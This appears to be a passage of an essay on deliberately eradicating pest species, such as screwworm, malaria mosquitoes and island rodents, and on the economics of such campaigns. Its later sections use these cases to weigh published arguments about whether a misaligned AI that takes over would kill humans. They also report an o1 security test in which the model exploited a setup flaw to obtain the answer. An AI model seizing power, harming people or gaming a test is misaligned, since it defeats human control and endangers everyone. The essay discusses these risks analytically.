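In May 2024, ethicists, ecologists and other scientists met in Arizona to discuss whether people should ever use genetic modification to make a species extinct. They concluded that it might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, Science, 2025). They count a species as fully extinct even if people keep some of its members in captivity. By that definition, the screwworm would be extinct even if a laboratory colony survived, just as smallpox is extinct despite the frozen vials.

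Most of the group found the argument for eradicating the screwworm compelling. The larvae cause severe pain to the animals they eat, including livestock, for which people are arguably more responsible than for wild animals. The fly's return to Central America also suggests that only worldwide eradication would be permanent. One objection is that a species may have intrinsic value, apart from any use to others, but philosophers disagree about whether every species does. The fly may also help to limit deer numbers or feed predators, although its removal from North and Central America is not known to have done much ecological harm.

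Eradicating the screwworm would mean clearing it from South America, where releasing sterile flies, the usual method, would probably cost too much. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use radiation to sterilise insects, still published a plan in 2020 to clear the continent with sterile flies. Kaebnick and colleagues describe a cheaper possibility. Scientists have bred a strain whose females die young unless they eat an antibiotic. If a factory released males of this strain without sterilising them, their daughters would die and their sons would pass on the gene for a few generations. Adding a gene drive would make the gene spread much further.

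The group thinks the argument for wiping out *Anopheles gambiae* may be even stronger, because malaria kills so many people. Other mosquitoes would probably take over its role. But defeating malaria requires removing only *Plasmodium*, the parasite that causes it, so people don't have to decide whether to wipe out the mosquito. Bed nets, vaccines, better health care and perhaps a gene drive that blocks the parasite might together eliminate it. Wiping out *Plasmodium* would also be deliberate extinction, but the group finds it easier to justify.

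The group is strictest about rats and mice. A gene drive that produced young of only one sex could clear an island more humanely than poison, but if a modified animal got off the island, the drive might spread through the whole species. The group says that neither it nor any other commentator would accept this method if it carried more than a negligible risk of global extinction. Scientists are therefore trying to design drives that fade with time or work only on the animals of one island. Karl Campbell's defence of killing goats in the Galápagos relied on a similar distinction between clearing an island and wiping out a species.

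Kaebnick and colleagues admit that their conclusions might partly reflect a dislike of parasites, or a habit of ranking some animals above others. Conservationists often say that all species have equal intrinsic value, but they have removed parasites from endangered animals even when this wiped out the parasite species, as with the condor louse. The group also points out that people who accept sterilising flies with radiation have little reason to reject genetic modification as such, since radiation damages genes too.

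They believe local people should have the most say over removing a pest from their land, and that Indigenous peoples should have a primary role. Extinction is harder to leave to local people because people far away also have a stake in whether a species exists. In The Hastings Center's summary, four of the group say deliberate extinction would require very strong moral reasons, the involvement of local communities in the decision, and a careful study of the environmental effects.

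### The arguments for acting and for waiting

Fredros Okumu, a malaria researcher, argues for testing gene drives in his Think Global Health article *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, nearly all of them in Africa and mostly children under five. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides and parasites to drugs, and malaria programmes received only $3.9 billion of the $9.3 billion they needed that year. Okumu wants African countries to run their own trials so they can judge the risks from evidence. If deaths stayed at the 2024 level, three to four million people would die of malaria in the five to seven years before a release in Tanzania could be considered. A first trial on one island would prevent few of those deaths, but each year the trial is delayed also delays any wider use.

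The company Oxitec has modified *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes so that their daughters die young. Repeated releases reduced the species by about 80% in part of the Cayman Islands and 95% at a site in Brazil. These results support using modified mosquitoes for control, but they fall short of eradication. Oxitec applied for American approval in 2010, and Rosen's *Mosquitoes are a choice* argues that regulation has held the company up ever since.

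Pueyo (2026) goes further in *Weapons of Mosquito Destruction*, claiming that people could already eradicate any mosquito species they chose. That is too strong, since nobody has released a gene drive in the wild, and resistance could stop one from working. Scientists can't find out whether a drive works in the wild, though, until some government allows a release.

People who favour restraint point out that a mistake might be permanent. Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, warns that nobody could recall a gene drive after its release, and that it would almost inevitably cross borders. A country that had refused permission might get the modified mosquitoes anyway. Scientists also have little experience to base their risk estimates on. These objections are weaker against Oxitec's mosquitoes, whose modification dies out, and against drives designed to fade.

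*Aedes aegypti* survived in the Americas partly because eradicating it required governments to cooperate, and some did not bother. A working gene drive would spread across borders, so one government could act alone, and neighbours that wanted to keep their mosquitoes would have to find a way to stop the drive.

### What is holding people back?

Lack of capability is a major reason people have not eradicated malaria mosquitoes. Before 2018, nobody had shown that a gene drive could eliminate even a caged population of them, and it is still unclear whether one would work in the wild. Worldwide eradication of *Anopheles gambiae* has been a serious prospect for less than a decade.

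But some of the delay comes from people who could allow trials and have not. If they were mainly worried about losing a species, they should object less to projects that leave the mosquitoes alive. The Tanzanian drive would leave them alive, but its release is still at least five years away. Burkina Faso shut down a project after a release that could not have ended a species. The reasons people gave there, and in the international talks, were mostly side effects, distrust and disagreement over who should decide. These reasons protect mosquitoes for now, but they would be much weaker if trials went well and governments came to trust the technology.

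Some people do care about the species itself. This best explains why even supporters of gene drives would not risk the global extinction of rats, which few people like. But they give up little by holding back, because they only want rats gone from certain islands and can use poison there, or a drive that cannot spread. Kaebnick's group also recommends sparing malaria mosquitoes, partly because there may be other ways to end the disease. Sparing the screwworm would mean paying for a barrier indefinitely and risking another outbreak, and most of the group would accept its extinction.

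## What decided between eradication and persistence

Side effects and distrust are now the main obstacles to using gene drives against mosquitoes. They mattered less in most earlier campaigns, where the outcome usually depended on whether people could reach every animal and whether more could get in from outside. The table compares the main cases. Costs are not adjusted for inflation, so they are only roughly comparable. The figure for Gough, from Science Times' *Gough Island Mice Still At Large* (2021), is the least certain.

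| Target and place | Motive | Area (km²) | Cost | Method | Outcome | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats and mice, South Georgia | Seabirds | 1,087 | £10 million | Poison bait from the air | Gone | Glaciers split the job into parts |
| Pacific rats, Henderson | Seabirds | 43 | £1.5 million | Poison bait from the air | Failed | A few dozen rats escaped the bait |
| Mice, Gough | Seabirds | 65 | About £9 million | Poison bait from the air | Failed | Some mice did not eat enough bait |
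| Goats, Santiago | Native plants and animals | 585 | $6.1 million | Hunting, mostly on foot | Gone | Managers paid for the last thousand |
| Goats, Isabela | Tortoises and forest | 4,588 | $4.1 million | Helicopters and Judas goats | Gone from the north only | People live in the south |
| Brown rats, Alberta | Crops | 17,400 (border zone) | C$500,000 a year | Inspection and poison | No resident population | Early start on a short border |
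| Brown rats, New York | Residents' complaints | One city | $4.7 million a year | Poison, rubbish containers | Still there | Food and shelter everywhere |
| Rats, New Zealand | Native birds | 270,000 | NZ$9 billion (estimate) | Traps and poison | Still on the mainland | No method for forests and cities |
| Screwworm, United States to Panama | Livestock | Much of a continent | About $1 billion | Sterile flies | Gone by 2006, back since 2023 | A barrier with little to spare |
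| Malaria mosquito, north-east Brazil | Malaria | 54,000 | About $1.75 million | Poison in breeding pools | Gone | Recent arrival, one organisation |
| *Aedes aegypti*, the Americas | Yellow fever | 11 million | $54 million in the United States alone | House inspections and DDT | Gone from 21 countries and territories, then back | Some governments did little |
| Smallpox virus | Human deaths | World | $300 million from 1967 | Vaccination | Gone from the wild | It infected only humans |
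| Rinderpest virus | Cattle deaths | World | About $5 billion | Vaccination | Gone from the wild | It needed cattle to persist |

Neither size nor spending explains the results. Brazil cleared an area more than a thousand times that of Henderson, where eradication failed. The Gough campaign cost about £1,400 a hectare and failed, while South Georgia's cost £92 a hectare and worked. A strong motive did not guarantee success either, since both mosquito campaigns aimed to stop people dying but only one achieved lasting eradication.

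Isolation explains the outcomes better. Sea, ice or bare lava surrounded the land that stayed clear, apart from Alberta, which pays for a barrier. The two viruses had no outside source to return from. The screwworm and *Aedes aegypti* both came back to countries that had land borders or busy ports connecting them to infested places. Barrett (2004) argues in *Economics of eradication vs control of infectious diseases* that eradicating a disease depends on success in the place with the least favourable conditions. For polio, he suggested this might be the Nigerian state of Kano. On Henderson, it may have been a few patches of forest with plenty of fruit.

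### When an attempt is worth making

A simple rule can relate cost, risk and motive. Let E be the one-off cost of attempting eradication and p its chance of success. Without eradication, each year control costs C and the target still does damage worth D. The target may also be worth V a year to some people, as goats are to hunters. If the attempt succeeds, guarding the cleared land costs G a year.

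Future costs count for less than present ones. With a discount rate r, a payment of X every year for ever is worth X/r today, so at 5% a pound a year is worth £20. The two choices then cost:

Control: (C + D − V)/r

Attempt: E + pG/r + (1 − p)(C + D − V)/r

The last term of the second line covers failure, after which control goes on as before. Subtracting one line from the other shows that the attempt is cheaper if

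E < p(C + D − V − G)/r

The screwworm campaign passes this test easily. Vargas-Terán, Hofmann and Tweddle, in *Impact of Screwworm Eradication Programmes Using the Sterile Insect Technique*, put its cost at about $1.3 billion over some 45 years, a little more than the round figure in the table. They also estimate that livestock producers gained $1.3 billion a year, which covers both the treatment they no longer needed and the animals they no longer lost, or C + D. Guarding the barrier cost about $20 million a year, and V was close to zero. At a discount rate of 5%, the right-hand side is

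p × ($1,300 million − $20 million)/0.05 = p × $25.6 billion

The campaign was therefore worth starting if it had more than about a 5% chance of success. The spending and savings actually came country by country, but the margin is wide enough that the timing hardly matters.

A more serious problem is that the barrier did not last. If a barrier has a chance h of failing each year, its expected benefits shrink as if the discount rate rose from r to r + h. Panama's barrier lasted about 17 years after the country declared eradication, which suggests an h of around 6%, although a single failure is weak evidence. The campaign would then have needed about an 11% chance of success to be worthwhile, which is still low.

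The same reasoning suggests that the governments spent too little on the barrier. According to Texas Monthly's *A U.S.-Mexico Partnership Beat Screwworms. Why Are They Back?* (2026), the United States and Mexico ended their joint commission in 2012 and closed the factory in Chiapas to save money. USDA has since made about $1 billion in emergency commitments because the barrier failed. Spending another $20 million a year on it would have been worthwhile if that had cut the yearly chance of such a failure by two percentage points, even ignoring ranchers' losses.

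The rule also assumes that whoever pays gets the benefit. Vargas-Terán and colleagues cite an estimate that producers in South America would gain $2.8 billion a year if the fly disappeared from the continent. At a 5% discount rate, that is worth $56 billion, enough to justify spending billions on even a poor chance of eradication. But the United States, which paid for most of the barrier, had much less to gain. If it expected the barrier to hold, clearing South America would save it only the cost of the barrier, which is worth $400 million at the same rate. The South American governments would have had to act together, because the continent has no known natural barrier, apart from Chile's borders, that would let them clear it in stages.

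#### What the rule leaves out

On South Georgia nobody was controlling the rats, so C was zero, and D was a loss of birds that had no market price. The rule can still be turned around to find how large D had to be:

D > rE/p + G + V

With E at £10 million, r at 5% and p at 88%, the general success rate for rats, D had to be at least £570,000 a year plus the cost of checking ships. The donors evidently thought the birds were worth that much. On Gough, where mice were killing about 2 million chicks and eggs a year, the same calculation with the 73% success rate for mice gives roughly 31 pence per chick or egg, before any cost of guarding the island. Most people who care about albatrosses would probably call that cheap, but the rule doesn't determine whether it is.

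Discounting is also harder to defend for birds than for money. At 5% a year, a chick saved 75 years from now counts for about a fortieth of one saved today. If the South Georgia pipit had died out, no later spending could have brought it back, and a yearly damage figure does not capture that well. The skuas and ducks that the poison killed count against eradication, as part of E.

The rule is too harsh in treating a failed attempt as a complete waste. The Gough Island Restoration Team (2022) reported that seabirds bred well after the unsuccessful baiting. A temporary benefit like this makes an attempt somewhat more attractive, especially if p is low.

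Control can be light or intense, but the rule treats C and D as fixed. *Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) models a government that chooses how many people to vaccinate. It finds that when eradication is possible, the best policy is either eradication or a low vaccination rate, never a high rate that falls short of eradication. This is probably because intense control costs nearly as much each year as eradication would, and it never ends. The choice on Santiago was similar, since holding the goats at 1,000 might have cost up to $1.5 million a year. The result suggests that a stronger party able to eradicate a weaker one has little reason to hold it near eradication for long.

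### What happens as capability grows

Better technology lowers E and G, which favours eradication. Helicopters and suitable poisons did this for rats on islands. But better technology can also lower C and D, which favours living with the target. *Wolbachia* has weakened the case for eradicating mosquitoes by making them less harmful.

This fits Brennan-Marquez's point that greater capability makes both elimination and avoidance easier. But greater capability could still change the odds, because some terms in the rule might not shrink.

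Suppose eradication would cost 40 a year, with the initial expense spread over time, while control and the remaining damage would cost 60. Someone values the target's survival at 5. Eradication is the better choice, because 40 + 5 is less than 60. Now suppose technology cuts the costs and the damage to a tenth, but the target's value stays at 5. Eradication then totals 9 and living with the target costs 6, so a preference that was too small to change the decision before is now enough to save the target.

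But if the target also occupies land worth 8 a year to the stronger party, living with it costs 14 and eradication is again the better choice. When all other costs become small, the decision depends on how much someone values the target compared with whatever it occupies. The campaigns in the table provide little evidence about this. Alberta's rats ate grain and goats ate plants that tortoises needed, but none of the campaigns aimed mainly to take land that people wanted to use themselves.

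In the Galápagos, better eradication methods have at least changed which obstacles matter, so that whether a target survives depends less on what hunters can do and more on what people will agree to. Carrion and colleagues write that island size no longer limits eradication for some species, and that the new difficulties are bureaucracy, money, political will and getting the agreement of those affected. Cruz and colleagues likewise expect the hard cases to be large islands where people live, though they also mention the expense of finding the last animals and confirming that none remain.

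### Does destruction become more expensive as it goes on?

Hunting supports Brennan-Marquez's claim that destruction becomes more expensive as it proceeds. If hunters search at random, finding the next goat takes twice as long when half as many are left, so the cost of each goat is about k/N, where N is the number remaining and k is a constant. Reducing the population from N₀ to N₁ then costs about

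k × ln(N₀/N₁)

Each time the goat population halves, the cost of removing each goat doubles, but the next halving requires removing half as many goats. Each halving therefore costs the same in total.

On Santiago, later halvings of the goat population cost less than earlier ones. Going from 79,579 goats to 1,000 took about 6.3 halvings and cost $4.1 million, or $650,000 per halving. Going from 1,000 to the last goat took about ten more and cost $2.0 million, or $200,000 per halving. The cost fell partly because some of the early money went on training and equipment, and partly because Judas goats later did much of the searching. The cost per goat still rose about fortyfold, as Brennan-Marquez would expect, but the whole campaign remained affordable.

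Rising costs should lead managers who only want fewer goats to stop once killing another goat costs more than the damage that goat does. They deter managers who want no goats less, because removing the last breeding pair ends the need for control.

The sterile insect technique avoids this rise in cost, but only if managers release enough good-quality sterile flies in the right places. Jamaica began a campaign in 1998 that its planners expected to take three years and cost $9 million. From August 1999 it released about 16 million sterile flies a week, or around 1,500 per square kilometre, more than the Central American campaigns used. Vargas-Terán and colleagues report that it had made little progress by the end of 2004, and mention several logistical problems. The cost rose because the campaign kept paying for releases that were not working, not because the flies were resisting or becoming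 scarce.

With aerial baiting, the organisers pay almost the whole cost in advance, so they risk the full sum at once instead of facing costs that grow with each step. The Henderson campaign spent about £20 per rat. If the team had known immediately about the 70 or so survivors and baited the island again, it would have spent more than £21,000 on each. Now that the population has recovered, another attempt would again cost around £20 per rat.

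Resistance from victims, which Brennan-Marquez expects, explains only a little of the cost of eradication. Some of the targets adapted, but none retaliated in an organised way. The clearest sabotage came from people who put goats back on cleared islands in the Galápagos.

### Unable or unwilling?

A target can survive because people tolerate it or because they cannot get rid of it. To distinguish the two, we can ask whether people would still leave it alone if removing it were free and easy and had no side effects.

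Seven of the surviving populations in the earlier sections persist mainly because people have not found a way to remove them: rats on Henderson, mice on Gough, mice on Midway, fire ants in the southern United States, rabbits in Australia, rats in large cities, and rats on the New Zealand mainland. Nearly all of them would probably be gone if removal were free.

Three more survive largely because governments that could have acted did not think it worth the effort. The United States gave up eradicating *Aedes aegypti*, no government has paid to clear the screwworm from South America, and Saskatchewan let rats spread for decades before it started a programme. This is a kind of tolerance, but it probably wouldn't protect the targets if removing them took no money or effort, because hardly anyone wanted them.

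Only the goats in inhabited parts of the Galápagos and the kiore on two small New Zealand islands clearly survive because people wanted them there. Malaria mosquitoes in Africa are harder to classify, because people have been both unable to eradicate them and cautious about doing so.

By this count, inability explains survival more than three times as often as a wish to keep the target does. The thirteen cases are not a random sample, so the exact ratio means little. Inability and unwillingness are also hard to separate. New York could probably get rid of far more of its rats by rebuilding its sewers and houses, but it would be odd to say that not doing so means it tolerates rats.

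Having a method is not enough either. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, quotes Edward Jenner, the pioneer of vaccination, who wrote in 1801 that his method would lead to the "annihilation" of smallpox. He was right, but the last natural case came 176 years later. Nobody wanted smallpox to survive, but for much of that time people lacked a vaccine that kept well in the heat and an organisation that could get it to every country.

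### Which cases get into the record

The 88% success rate for removing vertebrates from islands is weak evidence of the chance of eradicating a target chosen at random, because managers usually try where they expect to succeed. Only 135 of the 998 islands in the database that Spatz and colleagues analysed had human inhabitants. Spatz and colleagues note that projects on large or inhabited islands are more complex and expensive, and can be more likely to fail. Eight countries, most of them rich, carried out 80% of the attempts. More than 80% of the world's archipelagos are thought to have invasive rodents, so there are still many islands that nobody has tried to clear.

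Unreported failures also inflate the success rate. If managers reported only half of their failures, the true rate would be about 79%, again excluding islands that the pest later reinvaded. The rate also depends on when the list was drawn up, since a list from 2022 would have counted the screwworm campaign as a lasting success.

These biases make eradication look easier than it is. A database of attempts also leaves out every population that people never wanted to remove, so it cannot show how often the strong leave the weak alone. Spatz and colleagues count 59 target species, compared with more than 70,000 known species of vertebrates. Even those 59 were targets only on islands where they were invasive. People often protect the same animals elsewhere, including cats, which were the target of 117 attempts.

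## Arguments over whether a misaligned AI would spare humans

People start pest eradication campaigns because they want the target gone, but Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argues that an AI could kill everyone without wanting humans gone. Some others who worry about AI takeover think his argument is incomplete. They say that humans might be easy to kill, but keeping them alive would take so few of the AI's resources that even slight concern for them could save them.

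### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, from April 2023, is about an AI that does not care at all about humans or other living things. Whatever it wants, it could get more of it with extra energy, and plants, animals and people contain energy. Soares recalls working out that burning a square metre of biosphere would release about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI could use that energy to develop faster, and so reach more galaxies before the universe's expansion put them out of range.

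Soares answers the objection that space contains far more energy than the Earth by arguing that the AI would not have to choose. It would consume the biosphere as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used, and it would take the Sun's energy as well. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze and everyone would die, even if the AI did nothing to them directly.

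Soares's other reason is that people who had built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch all of them forever. Alberta takes a similar view of a single rat, which does almost no harm itself but could start a population. One commenter answered that guarding people would take few resources, because even several AI guards for each person would not use much energy compared with the person's own body.

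Cows and horses look like counterexamples, since people are much more powerful than both but have not wiped out either. According to Soares, cows survive because people can't yet turn the same material into anything more useful, and laboratory-grown meat may change that. The number of horses fell steeply after the car arrived, and the rest survive because some people like them. An AI that enjoyed having humans around would let them live too, but Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it fully.

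Horse numbers fell without an eradication campaign when owners stopped breeding animals that were no longer worth the cost of feeding. Lists of attempted eradications leave out cases like this, and the horse's decline is much closer to what Soares fears than the campaign against rats on South Georgia.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, works out what leaving the Earth its sunlight would cost. A planet of radius R at a distance d from the Sun intercepts a fraction of the Sun's light equal to

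πR² / (4πd²) = R² / (4d²)

The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI with a Dyson sphere would therefore lose that share of its energy if it left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

Yudkowsky compares asking a misaligned AI to spare the sunlight that reaches Earth to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire worth $170 billion, for $77. That is about the same share of Arnault's wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to hand it over unless he wants to.

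The same calculation shows that an AI able to use the Sun's full output would gain very little by burning the biosphere. If Soares's figure is right and applies to the whole planet, the biosphere holds about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun gives off that much in less than a thousandth of a second. The energy might still matter to an AI confined to the Earth.

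Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system makes no difference to whether an AI would spare humans. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI could therefore keep people alive with far less than the Sun's output, but it would not do so unless it wanted to, however much energy it had.

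Yudkowsky's argument assumes that some AI would keep wanting more energy after it had plenty. He expects this because companies make money from AIs that solve hard problems, and training an AI to solve them also teaches it to be persistent. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 exploited a mistake in the test setup to start the program and make it print the answer. This is good evidence that an AI can persist at a task it is given, but weak evidence that it would want all of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that if one company built an AI that was content with a single solar panel, that company or a competitor would build a more ambitious one.

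### Could humans pay for their place?

People who expect humans and AI to trade often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania takes 50 hours. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries end up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours instead of 26 and Sylvania works 45 instead of 50.

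This shows that trading is better than having no contact, but not that it is better for Freedonia than taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky points out that horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate. To be worth keeping, humans would likewise have to produce more of what an AI wanted than the AI could produce with the same sunlight, and he thinks it would be odd if they could.

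Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful. In this economic model, which Thompson revised in June 2026, an AI that cares only about paperclips needs zinc that belongs to humans, and can either buy it or steal it. It buys the zinc if humans can punish theft severely enough. Thompson then makes the humans' position steadily worse:

- If humans cannot punish the AI but can move to the territory of a rival AI, the first one limits what it takes so that they will stay.
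- If there is only one AI and nowhere to go, a patient AI behaves like a ruler who collects taxes. It takes part of what people produce each year, because taking too much would leave less to take later.
- If the AI has no long-term interest in humans, they can refuse to produce more than they need to live on. To get anything more, the AI has to pay in advance.

Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome requires an AI that humans can neither punish nor escape, and that is also short-sighted.

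All of this depends on the AI wanting what humans make. A ruler spares taxpayers to collect taxes, but would gain more by replacing them if machines could produce more on the same land. Thompson's model is therefore a better guide to the period when AIs still need human labour than to what follows.

A post from the research group AI Impacts, which Soares was partly answering, argues that this time might not come as soon as the comparison with ants suggests. Ants could do useful jobs for people, such as cleaning up small particles, and the main obstacle is that nobody can tell them what to do. An AI could talk to humans, as Brennan-Marquez also says, which removes one obstacle to trade. But talking would not have helped the horses, because people could already direct them.

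#### The argument about mosquitoes

Mosquitoes have become a test case in this debate. One side argues that people don't trade with mosquitoes because the two cannot make a deal, not because people are stronger. If mosquitoes could understand an offer of unlimited cattle or pig blood in return for never biting anyone, people would choose the trade even if they cared nothing for mosquitoes, because providing the blood would be easier than eradication and would do less environmental damage. Better technology would make both eradication and blood cheaper, so anyone who expects people to choose eradication eventually has to explain why its cost would fall faster.

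Those who doubt that an AI would spare humans reply that people are close to being able to kill every mosquito and might do so even if they could trade with them. Eradication costs money once, and its benefits last forever. They add that the case for sparing humans is weaker, because mosquitoes would stop doing harm as their side of the trade, while humans would go on occupying land and using energy that an AI could put to other uses.

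Under the decision rule for pest campaigns, at a 5% discount rate, eradication is cheaper than supplying blood if its cost, including any environmental damage, is less than 20 times the yearly cost of the blood. The cost of eradication might also fall faster, because a single gene drive release might be enough, whereas somebody would have to deliver the blood every year.

Some cities release mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to spread dengue. The result is close to what people might seek in a trade with mosquitoes, which survive but transmit less disease. This works because people object mainly to the disease. If an AI objected to the space humans take up, it could not solve the problem as easily without moving or shrinking the human population.

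### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered Soares in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he thinks Soares's reasons would justify an estimate closer to 1%, because Soares ignores how little the AI would gain from killing people.

Christiano guesses that killing humans would increase the resources available to an AI by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of the gain would come from speed. An AI that built industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might delay it by about a month. If the resources it could ever reach shrink by one part in five billion each year as distant galaxies move out of range, a month's delay would reduce them by one part in 60 billion.

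A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people willingly spend far more than that on many things, including protecting the environment, helping strangers and honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. If an AI's preferences were even roughly as varied, it might easily use a trillionth of its resources to keep humans alive. Because that share is so small, he argues, even a slight preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources, so people should be arguing about that preference.

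He gives three reasons why an AI might kill humans anyway, and considers each more likely than complete indifference:

- AIs might fight each other. A month's delay costs almost nothing when a single AI controls everything, but it could be disastrous in a war. If two equal rivals each double their factories every month and one pauses for a month, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
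- A relatively weak AI might kill many people while seizing power, for example by carrying out threats, or because it had no other reliable way to stop them from resisting.
- An AI might have preferences that conflict with human survival. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, be too impatient to accept any delay, or just dislike humans.

Disagreement among people saved some of the goats in the Galápagos. In the war Christiano describes, however, competition would keep AIs from sparing humans even if they preferred to. Division among AIs might therefore help or harm humans, depending on whether the AIs could settle their disputes without racing each other.

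### Soares's answer

Soares replied that he hadn't thought much about these cases, because he cares mainly about whether the long-term future goes well, and an AI takeover would ruin that even if some humans survived. He does not expect long fights over resources, since he thinks one AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. He also said he had meant only to explain why a completely indifferent AI would kill people, and he later added a sentence to the post to clarify this. The claim that an AI would be indifferent needs a separate argument.

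He concedes that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects it to satisfy that preference by building an improved copy of humanity, which he does not count as sparing anyone. He suggests that human conservationists might do much the same to nature if they could, redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares defended their view at greater length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which AI Frontiers outlines in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, lists the book's three main premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroyed humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The book's fifth chapter addresses the hopes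 that humans would be useful trading partners or that the universe is big enough for everyone. Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, mainly replies that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, supposes that an AI had a small preference for "free people getting what they want". The authors still doubt that the result would be good, because the AI's other preferences would distort this one and there are many ways to interpret it. As illustrations rather than predictions, they suggest that the AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them because there are so many.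 They think that few of the ways an AI could care about humans are ones humans would welcome, and that today's training methods are too crude to produce one of them.

Soares makes a similar point with a parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. In the story, an AI burns humanity and the biosphere for fuel, strips the Sun of hydrogen and fills the galaxies with puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. The puppets look vaguely human because of something the AI picked up in training.

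People have altered mosquitoes with *Wolbachia* for human purposes, but mosquitoes, unlike humans, have no opinion about being altered. Whether humans would count as surviving after an AI altered them depends on how much it changed them, and even a small preference could lead an AI to leave them mostly unchanged. The supplement lists many bad ways an AI could care about humans without showing how likely each one is. AIs that learn from human writing may be more likely to pick up ordinary human ideas of kindness than the list suggests.

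### Would a small preference count for anything?

Another objection to Christiano's reasoning, raised in the discussion of Ryan Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is that a billionth of everything an AI could reach might be a whole galaxy. One critic compared the AI's choice to buying fruit. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI with a slight preference for human survival might likewise choose the extra galaxy.

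Whether it would depends on how the AI values additional resources. Let W be its total resources, ε the fraction that it would give up by sparing humans, and b the value that it places on their survival. If it values every extra unit as much as the last, sparing humans costs it εW, so it spares them only if

b > εW

The richer the AI is, the more it has to care. But if its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources, so that doubling them always adds the same amount, sparing humans costs

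ln W − ln(W − εW) ≈ ε

The AI then spares humans if b > ε, no matter how many resources it has. If ε is one billionth, almost any concern for humans would be enough.

Greenblatt replied that he has in mind an AI that will give up a small share of its resources out of respect for what existing beings want, and that he was not relying on this kind of diminishing return. Many people have preferences like this. Even those who mostly want to do as much good as possible, he says, probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that minds with a different origin from humans need not share this trait, and that anyone who knew how to produce it reliably would have solved most of the alignment problem.

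Both sides are partly right. Greenblatt's argument only requires the trait to appear fairly often, and AIs trained on human behaviour might have it that often even if nobody knows how to guarantee it. But nobody has seen how an AI behaves when it can choose between a galaxy and a planet full of people, so there is little evidence for estimating how likely the trait is.

### Greenblatt's estimates

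Numbers in this debate are easy to misread because they refer to different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that when people in the industry give their "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, some mean human extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Greenblatt's estimates, published in September 2025, are narrower in scope and cover only how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over.

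He estimates that about 50% of people would die on average in an AI takeover, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25%. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent, and he counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover. He warns that the subject is very speculative. He considers three ways people might die.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers industrial expansion the largest danger. AIs might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and humans would die unless something motivated the AIs to keep them alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motivation at 85%. It might come from the AIs' own preferences, or from a deal with aliens or others who cared about humans. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, because the AIs were impatient, were racing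 each other or never got round to acting on it. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. After allowing for AIs that care a good deal more, or that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

An AI might never get round to sparing humans, even if doing so needed few resources. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out very small tasks that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. The screwworm barrier in Panama cost little compared with what it saved, but governments still let it become too weak, so low cost alone does not ensure that a programme is maintained. An AI might be more reliable than a government.

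People might also die in the takeover itself. Killing many of them could make the takeover more likely to succeed or help the AIs keep power afterwards, and earlier failed attempts could kill people too. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects these causes to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He thinks more people would die if the AIs were weaker, because they would find it harder to take control without killing.

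His remaining route is that AIs might actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in their training. He gives this an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of extinction. Adding the three chances of extinction gives about

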